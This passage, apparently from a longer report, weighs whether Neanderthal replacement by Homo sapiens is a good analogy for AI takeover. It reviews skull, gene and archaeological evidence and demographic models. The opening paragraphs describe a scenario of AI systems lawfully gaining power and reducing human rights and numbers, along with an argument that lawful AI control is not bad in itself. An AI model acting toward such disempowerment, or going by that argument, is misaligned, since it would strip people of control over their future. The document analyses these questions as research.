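People might still fare badly under such a peace. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also took part in the discussion, imagined AI systems that gain power without violence and then conclude that people use too many resources. The systems lawfully reduce people's rights and later their numbers, until a small population remains in something like a nature reserve. Barnett replied that he too wanted people to shape the future as well as they could, but that lawful AI control was not bad in itself. He saw no reason to object if silicon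 robots that behaved and felt exactly as people do lawfully acquired most of the world's wealth. The two disagreed about what would count as a disaster, which evidence about Neanderthals cannot settle.

Grunewald replies that similar deterrents to violence did not save the Neanderthals. This is somewhat persuasive even if the two species were equally intelligent, because ordinary competition can remove a population whatever the size of the cognitive gap. But the reply depends on competition having caused much of the Neanderthals' disappearance. If interbreeding caused most of it, the nearest parallel is Barnett's own suggestion that merging with AI may be people's best hope of surviving in the long run.

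Finding out what happens by default would take many cases. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) looked for starting probabilities in several sets of past events that an AI takeover might resemble, and warned that they were not conclusive. The result depends heavily on which events are included. The Neanderthals alone give a rate of one in one, and adding Africa's surviving elephants would lower it. Barnett would add everyday life, because he shares few values with most people on Earth and they have not violently disempowered him. But those people are his near-equals in intelligence, so his example has the same weakness as LeCun's.

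### Neanderthals brought back

In another online discussion, a participant proposed a thought experiment that reverses the positions of the two species. Scientists revive the Neanderthals, engineer them to be smarter and stronger than people, and integrate them into modern society, where their numbers grow until they could defeat everyone else if they united. The participant doubted that people would then face a substantial chance of extinction, at least in the near to medium term, even if the Neanderthals had quite different values on average. The Neanderthals could kill everyone else but would probably have several reasons not to want to. The participant thought that anyone who predicted extinction, whether from these Neanderthals or from AI, should explain how and why it would happen.

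Another participant pointed out that the discussion had been about taking over the world, which need not involve extinction. This participant thought AI was reasonably likely to take over but unlikely to then kill everyone, and said a world controlled by Neanderthals didn't seem very bad.

The example shows that being able to destroy people is different from having a reason to, but the confidence it inspires about AI is harder to justify. Neanderthals were humans who raised children, ate the same food as *Homo sapiens* and had families with them. Revived ones would also grow up among people, under human laws. Their rule sounds tolerable mostly because of that kinship, and an AI might have none of it. Kinship also did not keep the Neanderthals from disappearing as a distinct population after they met *Homo sapiens*.

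### Doubts about the size of the gap

Only one of the disagreements between Barnett and Grunewald was about Neanderthal intelligence. Grunewald thought Neanderthals were probably less capable or less coordinated than *Homo sapiens* in many ways, but Barnett was unconvinced by the evidence.

But weak evidence for a gap doesn't show that there was none. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the two species were identical in intelligence and that *Homo sapiens* was half an SD ahead. With the factors of 1.2 and 20 used earlier, learning that the lead was half an SD would raise their confidence in the larger factor from 50 to 61 percent, and learning that there was no lead would leave it at 50. While they don't know which is true, their confidence should be about 56 percent.

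## How large the cognitive gap was

Researchers can't test Neanderthals directly, so they estimate the cognitive gap from skulls, DNA and the things Neanderthals made. Brain size, the simplest measure, gives no sign that *Homo sapiens* was ahead. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average brain volume of 1,415 millilitres for 25 adult Neanderthals, ranging from 1,172 to 1,740. That is slightly more than the average for people today. Some of the extra tissue may have been needed to control a heavier body, as The NESS's *Neanderthal Brains* (2022) suggests, in which case it would not have improved their ability to think.

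Braincase shape separates the two species more clearly. Neanderthals had long, low skulls, while people today have rounder ones. Present-day braincases vary in roundness, but all differ clearly from those of Neanderthals, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Frequently asked questions* (2018). For decades, researchers took this difference as a sign that Neanderthals were worse at language, planning or remembering.

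### Fitting modern brains into fossil skulls

A brain decays soon after death, but the inside of the skull preserves its outline. Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues (2018), in *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*, used that outline to estimate the sizes of the brain's regions. They made digital models of the inner surfaces of eight skulls, four from Neanderthals and four from early *Homo sapiens*. They also averaged the brain scans of 1,185 living people to produce a typical modern brain and braincase. Using a method called deformation mapping, a computer then calculated how to stretch and bend that braincase to match each fossil, and applied the same changes to the brain inside.

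The team tested the method on living people by predicting the surface of their brains from their braincases alone, with an average error of 1.8 millimetres. They also predicted bonobo brains from chimpanzee brains and the reverse, with an average error of 2.1 millimetres. Those two species separated at least 1.5 million years ago, much earlier than Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* did. This is good evidence that the method can recover the outside of a related species' brain, but the ape test did not check the sizes of the regions inside.

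The eight skulls showed no significant difference in total brain volume, and the frontal lobes did not differ either, although the team had expected them to. The clearest difference was the one already mentioned, in the cerebellum, a densely folded structure at the lower back of the brain. It averaged 12.7 percent of the volume of the cerebrum, the main part of the brain, in Neanderthals. In early *Homo sapiens* it averaged 13.5 percent, and in living people 13.6 percent. Dividing the published volumes gives a figure for each skull:

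| Skull | Species | Cerebellum relative to cerebrum |
|---|---|---|
| Amud 1 | Neanderthal | 14.0% |
| La Ferrassie 1 | Neanderthal | 13.1% |
| La Chapelle-aux-Saints 1 | Neanderthal | 12.1% |
| Forbes' Quarry 1 | Neanderthal | 11.6% |
| Skhul 5 | *Homo sapiens* | 13.9% |
| Qafzeh 9 | *Homo sapiens* | 13.7% |
| Mladeč 1 | *Homo sapiens* | 13.7% |
| Cro-Magnon 1 | *Homo sapiens* | 12.9% |

The highest figure is from a Neanderthal, and the lower Neanderthal average comes mostly from two skulls, La Chapelle-aux-Saints and Forbes' Quarry. These two are not fully independent, because both were damaged and the team used each to fill in missing parts of the other. The repairs to La Chapelle-aux-Saints included the base of the skull, which is close to the cerebellum.

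The difference passed the team's test of statistical significance, but that test relied mainly on how much the 1,185 living people varied. The four Neanderthals varied about twice as much. If the test had used only the variation among the eight fossils, a difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in five. The team checked its results by simulating thousands of extra brains for each species, but it assumed that Neanderthals varied as much as living people do, and simulated brains can't make up for having only four real Neanderthal skulls.

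To see whether the cerebellum matters for thinking, Kochiyama and colleagues then compared its size with the scores of 1,095 young adults on seven kinds of mental test, adjusting for overall head size, age and sex. People with larger cerebellums did slightly better on six of the seven, including tests of language and memory. The strongest link was with attention and inhibition, the ability to ignore distractions and hold back a wrong response. Even there, the published statistics imply a correlation of only about 0.13, which means that cerebellum size accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in scores.

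The team suggested that Neanderthals may have been less able to innovate when their environment changed. Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary psychologist at Oxford who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that the study overstated the cerebellum's role in higher thought. He thinks the cerebellum mostly coordinates the work of other brain regions.

### Schoenemann's comparison with living people

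To help judge whether the differences between the skulls were large, *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered* (Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) applied deformation mapping to brain scans from two groups of living people, one American and one Chinese. In 9 of 13 brain regions, these groups differed more from each other than Neanderthals had differed from early *Homo sapiens* in the earlier research.

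News reports disagree about the number of people scanned. Live Science gives 100 Americans of European ancestry and 100 Han Chinese, while GB News' *Cavemen who died 40,000 years ago were just as smart as humans* gives 200 of each. The paper's abstract doesn't settle it. The discrepancy matters little, because chance would typically move the difference between the two groups' averages by about a seventh of an SD with 100 people in each group and about a tenth with 200. With four skulls on each side, chance would move the difference by about seven-tenths of an SD. The fossils are by far the weaker part of the comparison, and the new study did not add any.

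Earlier scans had found differences in brain shape between such groups. *Comparison of the brain development trajectory between Chinese and U.S. children* describes a standard brain, built from scans of 56 Chinese men, that was about 8 millimetres shorter, 8 millimetres wider and 13 millimetres lower than a standard North American one. Researchers do not treat such differences as evidence that one group is cleverer. Schoenemann told Scientific American that anyone who considers the Neanderthal cerebellum evolutionarily important would have to say the same about similar differences between living populations, a claim that the great majority of recent research does not support.

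Schoenemann and colleagues also predicted that the differences in anatomy would produce gaps in ability of 0.14 SD or less. A gap of 0.14 SD is about 2 points on an IQ scale, where one SD is 15 points.

A bell curve shows how many people in a population have each level of ability. If two such curves have the same spread and their averages are 0.14 standard deviations apart, about 94 percent of the area under one also lies under the other. The table compares this overlap with the overlap for larger gaps.

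| Gap | Overlap of the two curves | Chance that a random *Homo sapiens* is abler than a random Neanderthal | Neanderthals above the *Homo sapiens* average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 SD | 94% | 54% | 44% |
| 0.5 SD | 80% | 64% | 31% |
| 1 SD | 62% | 76% | 16% |
| 2 SD | 32% | 92% | 2% |

A gap of 0.14 SD would be very hard to notice in daily life, and Schoenemann said he didn't think anyone would detect a difference if Neanderthals were alive today. But people at least two SD above the Neanderthal average would be about 1.4 times as common among *Homo sapiens* as among Neanderthals. Schoenemann and colleagues doubt there was enough time for such a small gap to matter, though Ogihara thinks it could have mattered.

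### Why the predicted gap was bound to be small

Researchers can predict a gap in ability by multiplying the gap in anatomy, in SDs, by the correlation between anatomy and ability. In Kochiyama and colleagues' data, the two species' cerebellums differed by about 1.6 SD, where the SD is that of living people. Multiplying this by the correlation of 0.13 gives a predicted gap in ability of about 0.2 SD, close to Schoenemann and colleagues' figure.

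With a correlation this weak, almost any anatomical difference predicts only a small cognitive gap. The cerebellums would have to differ by nearly 8 SD for the predicted gap to reach 1 SD. The actual gap could still be much larger than the predicted one. Similarly, if the size of a school's building barely predicts its exam results, two schools with similar buildings will have nearly the same predicted results, even though one may teach much better than the other.

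Schoenemann told Live Science that he would expect only a very small gap because the correlations between brain anatomy and cognition are "very weak". But a weak correlation also means that anatomy reveals little about the true gap. The estimate of "0.14 SD or less" is only the gap predicted from skulls, and the true gap could be larger.

If *Homo sapiens* was 1 SD ahead in cognitive ability, and ability and the cerebellum were related between the species as they are among living people, the expected difference in the cerebellum would be only about 0.13 SD. Chance differences between two sets of four skulls are about five times as large, so the fossils would look much the same whether the true gap was zero or 1 SD.

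A correlation among living people may also miss whatever set the two species apart. If all living people share a change in brain wiring, a study of differences in their scores won't detect it, even if it gave them all an advantage over Neanderthals. Deformation mapping can't detect such a change either, because it starts with a modern brain and only changes its shape. *Early humans and computational paleoneurology* (Bruner, 2026) describes a similar reconstruction of much older hominins. The reconstruction showed no major change in the frontal cortex, but Bruner notes that changes in connections, fine tissue structure or chemical signalling there would be hard to detect in any fossil.

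The comparison also depends on which *Homo sapiens* skulls are used. Bruner, Battaglia-Mayer and Caminiti (2022), in *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*, report that *Homo sapiens* between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago had brains shaped much like those of Neanderthals. Later populations developed a pronounced bulge in the upper parietal lobe, a region near the top and back of the head that helps people judge space and guide their hands. This change roughly coincided with more complex tools, projectile weapons and drawing.

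Kochiyama and colleagues found larger parietal regions in living people than in Neanderthals, but no such difference between Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens*. Two of the four early *Homo sapiens* skulls they used, Skhul 5 and Qafzeh 9, are at least 90,000 years old. The *Homo sapiens* who later spread across Europe may have had brains more like those of living people, and averaging them with much older skulls could hide how they differed from Neanderthals. But the parietal bulge is weak evidence of greater ability. It may come partly from changes in the skull, such as a smaller face, and Bruner and colleagues themselves urge caution about inferring how people thought from the shape of their brains.

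### What Neanderthals made and did

The archaeological record is better evidence against a very large gap, because it shows what Neanderthals could do. They made birch glue and hunted elephants, as described above, and ScienceAlert lists signs that they dived for shells, used tools to make fire, prepared antibacterial medicines and tailored clothes. They also processed bones for fat on a large scale, in what Smithsonian magazine calls a "fat factory". Some of these claims are less secure than others, but many of the skills require several steps in the right order and produce a result only at the end.

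Archaeologists who believe in a meaningful gap usually accept that Neanderthals were skilled. Wynn and Coolidge (2004) argued in *The expert Neandertal mind* that Neanderthals had the same kind of expertise as modern people, the kind that lets an experienced craftsman draw on many practised routines without thinking each one through. But they thought Neanderthals may have had less working memory, the ability to keep several pieces of information in mind at once, which people need to compare possibilities and combine ideas in new ways. Someone with less of it might make an excellent spear by a familiar method but seldom invent a new one, which would explain why innovations are rare in the Neanderthal record.

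That rarity has other explanations. The NESS considers it unlikely that culture alone explains why Neanderthals used the same toolkit for more than 100,000 years and never developed farming or writing. But *Homo sapiens* had no farming or writing either until tens of thousands of years after the Neanderthals disappeared, and early *Homo sapiens* made flake tools much like those of the Neanderthals. *Homo sapiens* later became highly inventive, so a shortage of inventions is poor evidence about inborn ability, unless their brains changed in the meantime.

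Even the later tools are hard to rank. *Homo sapiens* made long, slender blades, while Neanderthals mostly made broader cutting tools. The NESS points out that the broader tools may have been more durable, although a long blade was easier to fix to a spear shaft.

In *Neandertal Demise* (2014), Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed the archaeological case for Neanderthal inferiority, including claims about weapons, hunting, diet and use of symbols. They compared Neanderthals with the *Homo sapiens* of the same period rather than with people who lived much later, and did not find enough difference to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance. They limited this conclusion to behaviour that leaves archaeological traces. Conversations, plans and most wooden objects don't survive.

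Wynn, Karenleigh Overmann and Coolidge replied in 2016 that researchers do not have to call Neanderthals either inferior to *Homo sapiens* or indistinguishable from them. They thought claims of no difference played down the distinct skull shapes and how much more often some behaviours appear at *Homo sapiens* sites. Their logic is fair. Villa and Roebroeks' review is strong evidence against a gap wide enough to be obvious from the tools, but a moderate gap could easily have left the same remains.

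Art is harder to judge. Nowell lists a Neanderthal "necklace" from Krapina, in Croatia, among the finds that changed researchers' views of the species. In 2018, Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues reported that mineral crusts covering painted marks in three Spanish caves were more than 64,000 years old. That would make Neanderthals the likely painters, since the earliest possible trace of *Homo sapiens* in western Europe is about 10,000 years younger. Randall White and many other specialists disputed the dates. *Homo sapiens* also left far more art, and more varied art, than Neanderthals did.

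If the Spanish dates are right, some Neanderthals made marks on cave walls, but the dates don't show how often they did so or what the marks meant to them. Producing less art might reflect less ability, less interest or fewer people to make it for. An article in Knowable Magazine describes an imaginary visitor who asks a Neanderthal why they drew or carved something and gets only a shrug. A lack of interest in pictures would be a mental difference, but not necessarily a sign of lower ability.

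### Genes and language

Researchers can use genetics to look for differences that don't show up in skulls or tools. In 2022, Anneline Pinson and colleagues studied TKTL1, a gene active in the developing brain. Nearly all living people carry a version whose protein differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid. In laboratory experiments on developing brain tissue, the modern version increased the number of cells that produce neurons, and so the number of neurons. The NESS took this as a sign that *Homo sapiens* had more densely packed neurons in the frontal cortex, and so probably an intellectual advantage.

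Roberto Herai and colleagues challenged that interpretation in a 2023 comment. They pointed out that some living people carry the Neanderthal version of the gene, and disputed that this one change could explain a cognitive difference between the species. Pinson's team replied that its experiments concerned the developing brain, and that the effect on adult brains was a separate question. The carriers have no obvious impairment, so a large effect from this gene alone is unlikely. A small effect, or one that depends on many other genes, remains possible.

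Other experiments have the same difficulty. Nowell describes one in which scientists gave human stem cells the Neanderthal version of NOVA1, a gene that controls many others, and grew them into tiny clusters of brain tissue. The clusters looked more like popcorn than spheres, and their neurons began firing sooner. In another study, three proteins that help dividing cells share out their chromosomes appeared to work more accurately in *Homo sapiens* than in Neanderthals. These experiments suggest that the two species' brains developed differently. But nobody knows how to infer a difference in reasoning or memory from the shape of a tissue cluster or the accuracy of cell division, and a change in development might not make adults any cleverer.

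Researchers can also study living people who have inherited Neanderthal DNA. In *Neanderthal-Derived Genetic Variation Shapes Modern Human Cranium and Brain*, people with more of it had skulls slightly more like those of Neanderthals, along with differences in the visual cortex and part of the parietal lobe. Anthropology.net's *Four missing letters of Neanderthal DNA* (2026) describes research by Hugo Zeberg and Svante Pääbo on a small deletion found in all five of the best-sequenced Neanderthals. Living people who have this deletion tend to have a slightly smaller occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. But Neanderthals had larger occipital lobes than *Homo sapiens*, according to National Geographic's *The Surprising Upside of Having a Little Neanderthal DNA* (2026), so many other genes must have had the opposite effect. Estimating the cognitive gap from the known effects of a few genes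 could therefore get its direction wrong, as well as its size.

Researchers agree more about language than about cognition as a whole. Nowell reports wide, though not universal, support for the view that Neanderthals' abilities to speak and hear language were similar to those of Homo sapiens. A study led by Jacob Michaelson of the University of Iowa added to that support in April 2026. His team used a score that combines the small effects of many genetic variants, grouped by their evolutionary history. Vessel (2026), in *Modern humans share genomic innovations for complex language with ancient Neanderthals*, reports that the study concluded the genetic basis for complex language was already present in both species.

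*The shape of the human language-ready brain* takes the opposing view. It accepts that Neanderthals may have had symbols, vocal learning and some syntax, but argues that their brains were not ready for language in the same way or to the same extent as those of *Homo sapiens*. It places the difference in how the brain connects grammar to meaning. Such a difference could greatly affect how well they planned and passed on knowledge, even if Neanderthals could hear and pronounce words just as well. The Iowa result makes it less likely that Neanderthals had no complex language, but it can't show that they used language as well as *Homo sapiens* did.

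### The range of possible gaps

Nowell concluded in 2023 that it was too soon to know whether newer brain and gene studies would lead to a consensus on Neanderthal cognition. Some researchers see no significant difference, while others still argue for differences in working memory or creativity. Schoenemann and colleagues have since weakened the skull-shape argument for a gap, but they did not measure the gap itself.

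The skulls and genes are too uncertain to show which species was more able. The evidence is compatible with no gap, a small Neanderthal lead, or a *Homo sapiens* lead of 0.14 or 0.5 standard deviations (SD), and a *Homo sapiens* lead of 1 SD is hard to exclude. If the gap was 1 SD, the average Neanderthal was about as able as someone at the 16th percentile of *Homo sapiens*, and many Neanderthals were above that level. A community like that could probably have kept up most of the crafts that archaeologists have found.

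A gap of 2 SD is much harder to believe. The average Neanderthal would have ranked below about 98 percent of *Homo sapiens*, yet small Neanderthal groups mastered demanding skills and passed them on for hundreds of thousands of years. A reasonable range is therefore from about zero to 1 SD in favour of *Homo sapiens*, with the lower half more likely. This range is a judgement, because no study has found a way to convert evidence such as glue, cave marks or brain tissue into SDs. The gap may also have varied between skills. Neanderthals could have equalled *Homo sapiens* in craft and memory for places but been well behind in combining ideas, or they could have been ahead in some skill that left no trace.

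## Whether so small an edge could replace a population in the time available

If *Homo sapiens* had a cognitive lead of 0 to 1 SD, the small-edge argument still needs an account of how that lead could have let them replace Neanderthals in Europe within a few thousand years. The usual explanation is that the advantage compounded, and simple arithmetic shows how large an advantage this would require.

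### How a small advantage compounds

The fitness advantage, written *s*, is the proportion by which one population outgrows another in each generation. If the number of Neanderthals stays the same while the number of *Homo sapiens* grows by 3 percent per generation, *s* is 0.03. It is also 0.03 if *Homo sapiens* numbers stay the same and Neanderthal numbers shrink by about 3 percent. After *t* generations, the ratio of *Homo sapiens* to Neanderthals is:

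ratio after *t* generations = starting ratio × (1 + *s*)^*t*

Higham and colleagues estimated the overlap at 2,600 to 5,400 years, which is roughly 100 to 200 generations. Over that time, an *s* of 1 percent multiplies the ratio by about 3 to 7, and an *s* of 5 percent multiplies it by about 130 to 17,000.

Suppose Neanderthals at first outnumber *Homo sapiens* by ten to one, and the replacement is nearly complete when *Homo sapiens* outnumber them by a hundred to one. In a region that can feed 20,000 people, about 200 Neanderthals would then remain, few enough that a run of bad winters could kill them all. The ratio of *Homo sapiens* to Neanderthals has to grow a thousandfold, which takes an *s* of about 7 percent over 100 generations or 3.5 percent over 200. With an *s* of 1 percent, it would take nearly 700 generations, or about 20,000 years.

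The edge needed depends heavily on the starting ratio of the two populations. An *s* of 2.3 to 4.7 percent would be enough if they began equal in number, and 1.2 to 2.3 percent if *Homo sapiens* began with ten times as many people. A steady flow of newcomers from outside Europe would lower the figure further. A larger starting population reduces both the edge *Homo sapiens* needed and how much of the outcome that edge explains.

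### Deciding the winner and doing it quickly

The formula leaves out chance and assumes that everyone competes with everyone else. Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, used a simulation that drops both simplifications. They placed 100 bands in a line, with 50 Neanderthal bands on one side and 50 *Homo sapiens* bands on the other. Bands died at random, and a copy of a neighbouring band took each empty place. When a band died at the border, its two neighbours belonged to different species and competed for the place. The simulation ran until only one species was left.

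With no advantage on either side, each species took over the whole line about half the time. But if *Homo sapiens* wins 51 of every 100 border contests, the standard formula for a random walk gives it an 88 percent chance of taking over. If it wins 52, the chance is 98 percent.

Shultz and colleagues calculated that if a band lasts 20 years, replacement takes at least 50,000 years when neither side has an advantage, which they consider far too slow to match the evidence. It takes about 10,000 years when *Homo sapiens* wins 55 percent of the contests. The same arithmetic gives about 24,000 years at 52 percent and 38,000 years at 51 percent. In this model, an edge can make the winner almost certain and still be much too small to complete the replacement within the known overlap.

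These times depend heavily on the model's design. In the simulation, bands compete only at a single border, so an advantage moves the border one step at a time and never compounds. In Europe, groups could meet in many valleys at once and travel long distances, which would have made replacement faster. The true pace was probably between the simulation's and the formula's.

Shultz and colleagues define the advantage in the simulation as a higher rate of replication, whatever the cause. They write that Neanderthals could have had equal or more sophisticated minds and still have lost, but they don't rule out a cognitive difference.

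### From ability to surviving children

The fitness advantage in the formula is roughly the cognitive gap, in SD, multiplied by how much each extra SD of ability increased the number of children who survived to have children of their own. Nobody can measure that increase for people living in Ice Age Europe, so the following figures are only illustrative.

If each SD of ability brought 20 percent more surviving children, the gap of 0.14 SD that Schoenemann and colleagues predicted from brain anatomy would give *Homo sapiens* a selective advantage (*s*) of 2.8 percent per generation. Over an overlap of 100 to 200 generations, the ratio of *Homo sapiens* to Neanderthals would grow by a factor of about 16 to 250. If there was one *Homo sapiens* for every ten Neanderthals at the start, there would be between 1.6 and 25 for every Neanderthal at the end. *Homo sapiens* would be the majority, but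 many Neanderthals would remain.

The calculation can also start from the thousandfold change and solve for the gain per SD that would produce it. The table includes two other estimates of the time available. Fifty generations is close to the shortest overlap that Djakovic and colleagues estimated for France and northern Spain. The overlap would be 480 generations (about 14,000 years) if the tooth from Grotte Mandrin belongs to *Homo sapiens*.

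| Generations available | *s* needed | Gain needed per SD if the gap was 0.14 SD | If the gap was 0.5 SD | If the gap was 1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.8% | 106% | 30% | 15% |
| 100 | 7.2% | 51% | 14% | 7% |
| 200 | 3.5% | 25% | 7% | 3.5% |
| 480 | 1.4% | 10% | 3% | 1.4% |

In a stable population, an average couple raises two children who survive to have children themselves. For a gap of 0.14 SD to explain the replacement over 100 to 200 generations of overlap, a couple 1 SD abler than average would have to raise 2.5 to 3. That would be a large effect for ability alone, since disease, accidents and the weather also affected which children survived. With a gap of 0.5 SD, the same couple would need to raise only about 2.1 to 2.3.

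Very large gains per SD would also make a population's average ability rise quickly, because abler people would have more surviving children, who would inherit some of their ability. Geneticists estimate the rise per generation by multiplying the gain per SD by the trait's heritability, the share of its variation that comes from inherited differences. With a gain of 25 percent and an assumed heritability of 30 percent, average ability would rise by 0.075 SD per generation, or 7.5 SD in 100 generations. Nothing in the archaeological record suggests that either species changed so fast.

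The gain to more capable individuals was therefore probably much smaller than 25 percent, at least over long periods. But a whole band can share the benefits of one member's ability. A clever tracker who feeds everyone may leave no more children than the others, so natural selection within the band does little to favor clever trackers. A population with more clever trackers could still outgrow its rival.

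### The objection that the overlap was too short

Schoenemann and colleagues are cautious in their objection about the short overlap. In the passage quoted by Live Science, they say it is "not clear" that such small differences could have meaningfully contributed to the replacement, and they accept that small differences can sometimes have significant evolutionary consequences. Taub (2026) goes further than the researchers in *Neanderthals Didn't Go Extinct Because Of Their Intelligence*, claiming that there was not enough time.

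The arithmetic supports the objection if the gap was 0.14 SD and cognitive ability was the only advantage, but not if the gap was 0.5 SD, which the skulls and tools can't rule out. A small edge could also have contributed to the replacement alongside other advantages. If *Homo sapiens* had a total advantage of 7 percent per generation, and 1 or 2 percentage points of that came from ability, the cognitive edge would have sped up the replacement but couldn't have completed it in time alone. This is close to Ogihara's view in Scientific American that even a minuscule gap played a part.

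The time available in any one place may have been shorter than the overlap across the whole continent. *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) cites estimates that *Homo sapiens* spread from the Levant into Europe at about 0.4 to 0.5 kilometres a year. At 0.4 kilometres a year, an advance of 2,000 kilometres takes 5,000 years. Much of the overlap could therefore be the time *Homo sapiens* took to reach the last Neanderthals, with replacement in each valley happening much faster. Such fast local replacement would require a larger advantage or more migrants. But the change was slow in some regions, such as the lower Danube.

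An overlap of thousands of years is also hard to explain if the advantage was very large. With an *s* of 50 percent, the thousandfold change would take 17 generations, or about 500 years. Shultz and colleagues cite a genetic simulation in which Neanderthals were 63 percent as fit as *Homo sapiens*, and even less fit under different assumptions about how their mutations worked. If Neanderthals had actually grown at 63 percent of the *Homo sapiens* rate each generation, the change would have taken about 15 generations. Either the true disadvantage was much smaller, or the two populations spent most of the overlap apart.

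### Small differences in births and deaths

Researchers have also modelled the Neanderthals' decline without making assumptions about their intelligence. In 1989, the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow used a demographic model to argue that a difference in mortality of a few percent could have been enough for *Homo sapiens* to replace them. Better planning could have given *Homo sapiens* a lower death rate, but so could warmer clothing, a more varied diet or fewer dangerous hunts.

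In *Living on the edge*, Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019) looked for the smallest changes that would have made the Neanderthals die out. Their model began with 35,000 women in three regions of Europe. No records of Neanderthal births and deaths exist, so they took their starting rates from modern hunter-gatherers and great apes. The rates varied at random from year to year but kept the population roughly stable on average. The team then lowered the fertility of women aged 18 to 20, because in large mammals the fertility of first-time mothers is among the first things to fall when conditions worsen. They ran each version of the model 10,000 times.

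| Fall in the fertility of young women | Intended time to extinction | Share of runs ending in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26% |
| 2.7% | 10,000 years | 53% |
| About 5% | 6,000 years | 75% |
| 8% | 4,000 years | 93% |

Infant deaths had a stronger effect. A 0.4 percent drop in infants' chance of surviving their first year was enough to end the population in about 10,000 years, and a 1 percent drop ended it in about 6,000.

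These changes are much smaller than the 3.5 to 7 percent in the worked example, partly because the population had to shrink by a smaller factor. Degioanni and colleagues counted a population as extinct once it fell below 5,000, on the grounds that it could no longer recover. A fall from 35,000 to 5,000 is sevenfold, compared with a thousandfold in the example. Over 4,000 years, with 25 years to a generation, that requires a decline of only about 1.2 percent per generation.

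The threshold is generous, because some estimates put the whole Neanderthal population as low as 5,000. The model also does not let birth and death rates improve as the population shrinks, though surviving hunters would usually have more game each and could raise more children. Wakano and colleagues note that Neanderthal numbers seem to have recovered repeatedly when the climate improved. A 1 percent decline might therefore have stopped by itself, unless another population moved in and took the spare game.

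The model shows that a lasting disadvantage too small for archaeologists to see could have ended the Neanderthals. But the team chose its rates to produce extinction in the right period, so the result isn't evidence that Neanderthals had such a disadvantage. The disadvantage also needn't be cognitive. Parents might lose one more infant in every hundred because they were slightly less able, or because equally clever neighbours had taken their best hunting grounds.

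Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* describes a larger simulation, by the Institute for Basic Science in South Korea, that compared possible causes including abrupt climate change, interbreeding and competition with *Homo sapiens*. Only competition could account for such a rapid disappearance. This supports the idea that *Homo sapiens* had some advantage, but a population can win a competition for food with better tools or greater numbers as well as with better minds.

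### How an advantage in culture could have been enough

In the models so far, the advantage stays the same from one generation to the next. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) let it grow in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*. They started from the Lotka–Volterra model, ecologists' standard model of two species competing for the same resources. Each species has a carrying capacity, the largest population its surroundings can support, and grows more slowly as the two populations together approach that limit.

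Gilpin and colleagues gave each species in their model a culture level, which could stand for the number or quality of its tools. A higher culture level raises the carrying capacity, because people with better tools can get more food from the same land. A larger population also produces more inventions, which raise the culture level. As a result, a population living alone can settle into either of two stable states, large with an advanced culture or small with a simple one, and its history may determine which.

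When the two species meet, a small group with an advanced culture can displace a larger group with a simpler one. The land can support many more people living as the newcomers do, so they multiply, taking food from the Neanderthals and becoming better able to maintain and improve their own culture. Gilpin and colleagues found displacement more likely when populations grow faster than culture changes, presumably because the newcomers can then become numerous before they lose skills because they are so few. It is also more likely when a more advanced culture directly makes a species a stronger competitor.

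Wakano and colleagues extended the model to populations spreading across a landscape, and their equations give a simple condition for replacement. Suppose a valley can support 100 people with a simple culture or 300 with an advanced one. Let *b* be how strongly a newcomer competes with a Neanderthal, relative to how strongly another Neanderthal does. It is 1 if the two groups live on exactly the same food and 0 if they never compete for anything. Once 300 newcomers with an advanced culture fill the valley, Neanderthals with a simple culture can't survive there if *b* is greater than 100/300, or one-third. They disappear if *b* is 0.5, but if it is 0.2, about 42 of them remain beside 292 newcomers.

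So a large difference in culture can lead to complete replacement even if the two species' diets only partly overlap. The formula for *s* omits this effect because it treats *s* as constant, while in this model the Neanderthals' prospects worsen as the newcomers multiply. Wakano and colleagues found that the newcomers could arrive in two waves. The first is sparse and has few skilled people, so it would leave few traces for archaeologists. A difference in culture can then set off the second. Unless the two species need almost exactly the same resources, they can coexist for a long time, which would fit a slow replacement.

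This mechanism does not require a cognitive gap. Gilpin and colleagues modeled species with equal cognitive ability as well as species that differed in their ability to learn. In *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (Stanford News, 2016), Marcus Feldman said that *Homo sapiens* did not necessarily owe their success to a genetic mutation that changed the brain. But the models start with one species ahead in culture and do not explain how it got there. They also leave out some things that may have helped the Neanderthals. For example, the version by Wakano and colleagues has no interbreeding and no borrowing of skills between species.

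A small difference in learning could have given *Homo sapiens* that lead in culture. In Wakano and colleagues' equations, a population reaches the higher carrying capacity only when it has enough skilled people. The share of people with the skill depends on how readily they acquire it and how often they lose it. Suppose the valley's population needs 52 skilled people to reach the higher capacity. If half the people have the skill, the population would have to reach 104, but it stays small because the valley can support only 100 people at the lower capacity. If people learn slightly better and 55 percent have the skill, 95 people are enough, and the population grows to 300.

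Here a small cognitive edge triples the population without having to compound over 100 generations. But this happens only if the population was already close to the threshold, and a few mild winters could also have lifted a population over the threshold without any cognitive edge.

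## Explanations that need no cognitive advantage

In some models, the Neanderthals disappear even though they are as able as *Homo sapiens*. The cause is steady migration from Africa in one model, the dangers of living in small groups in another, and interbreeding in a third.

### Migration and chance

Oren Kolodny, a biologist then at Stanford, wanted to calculate how large an advantage *Homo sapiens* must have had. According to Bangor Daily News' *Humans didn't outsmart the Neanderthals we just outlasted them* (2017), he first needed a null hypothesis, a simple account of what would have happened by default. He and Marcus Feldman built a neutral model, in which neither species has an advantage and only chance and migration determine which survives. The Neanderthals still vanished in this model (Kolodny and Feldman, *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined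 by migration*, 2017).

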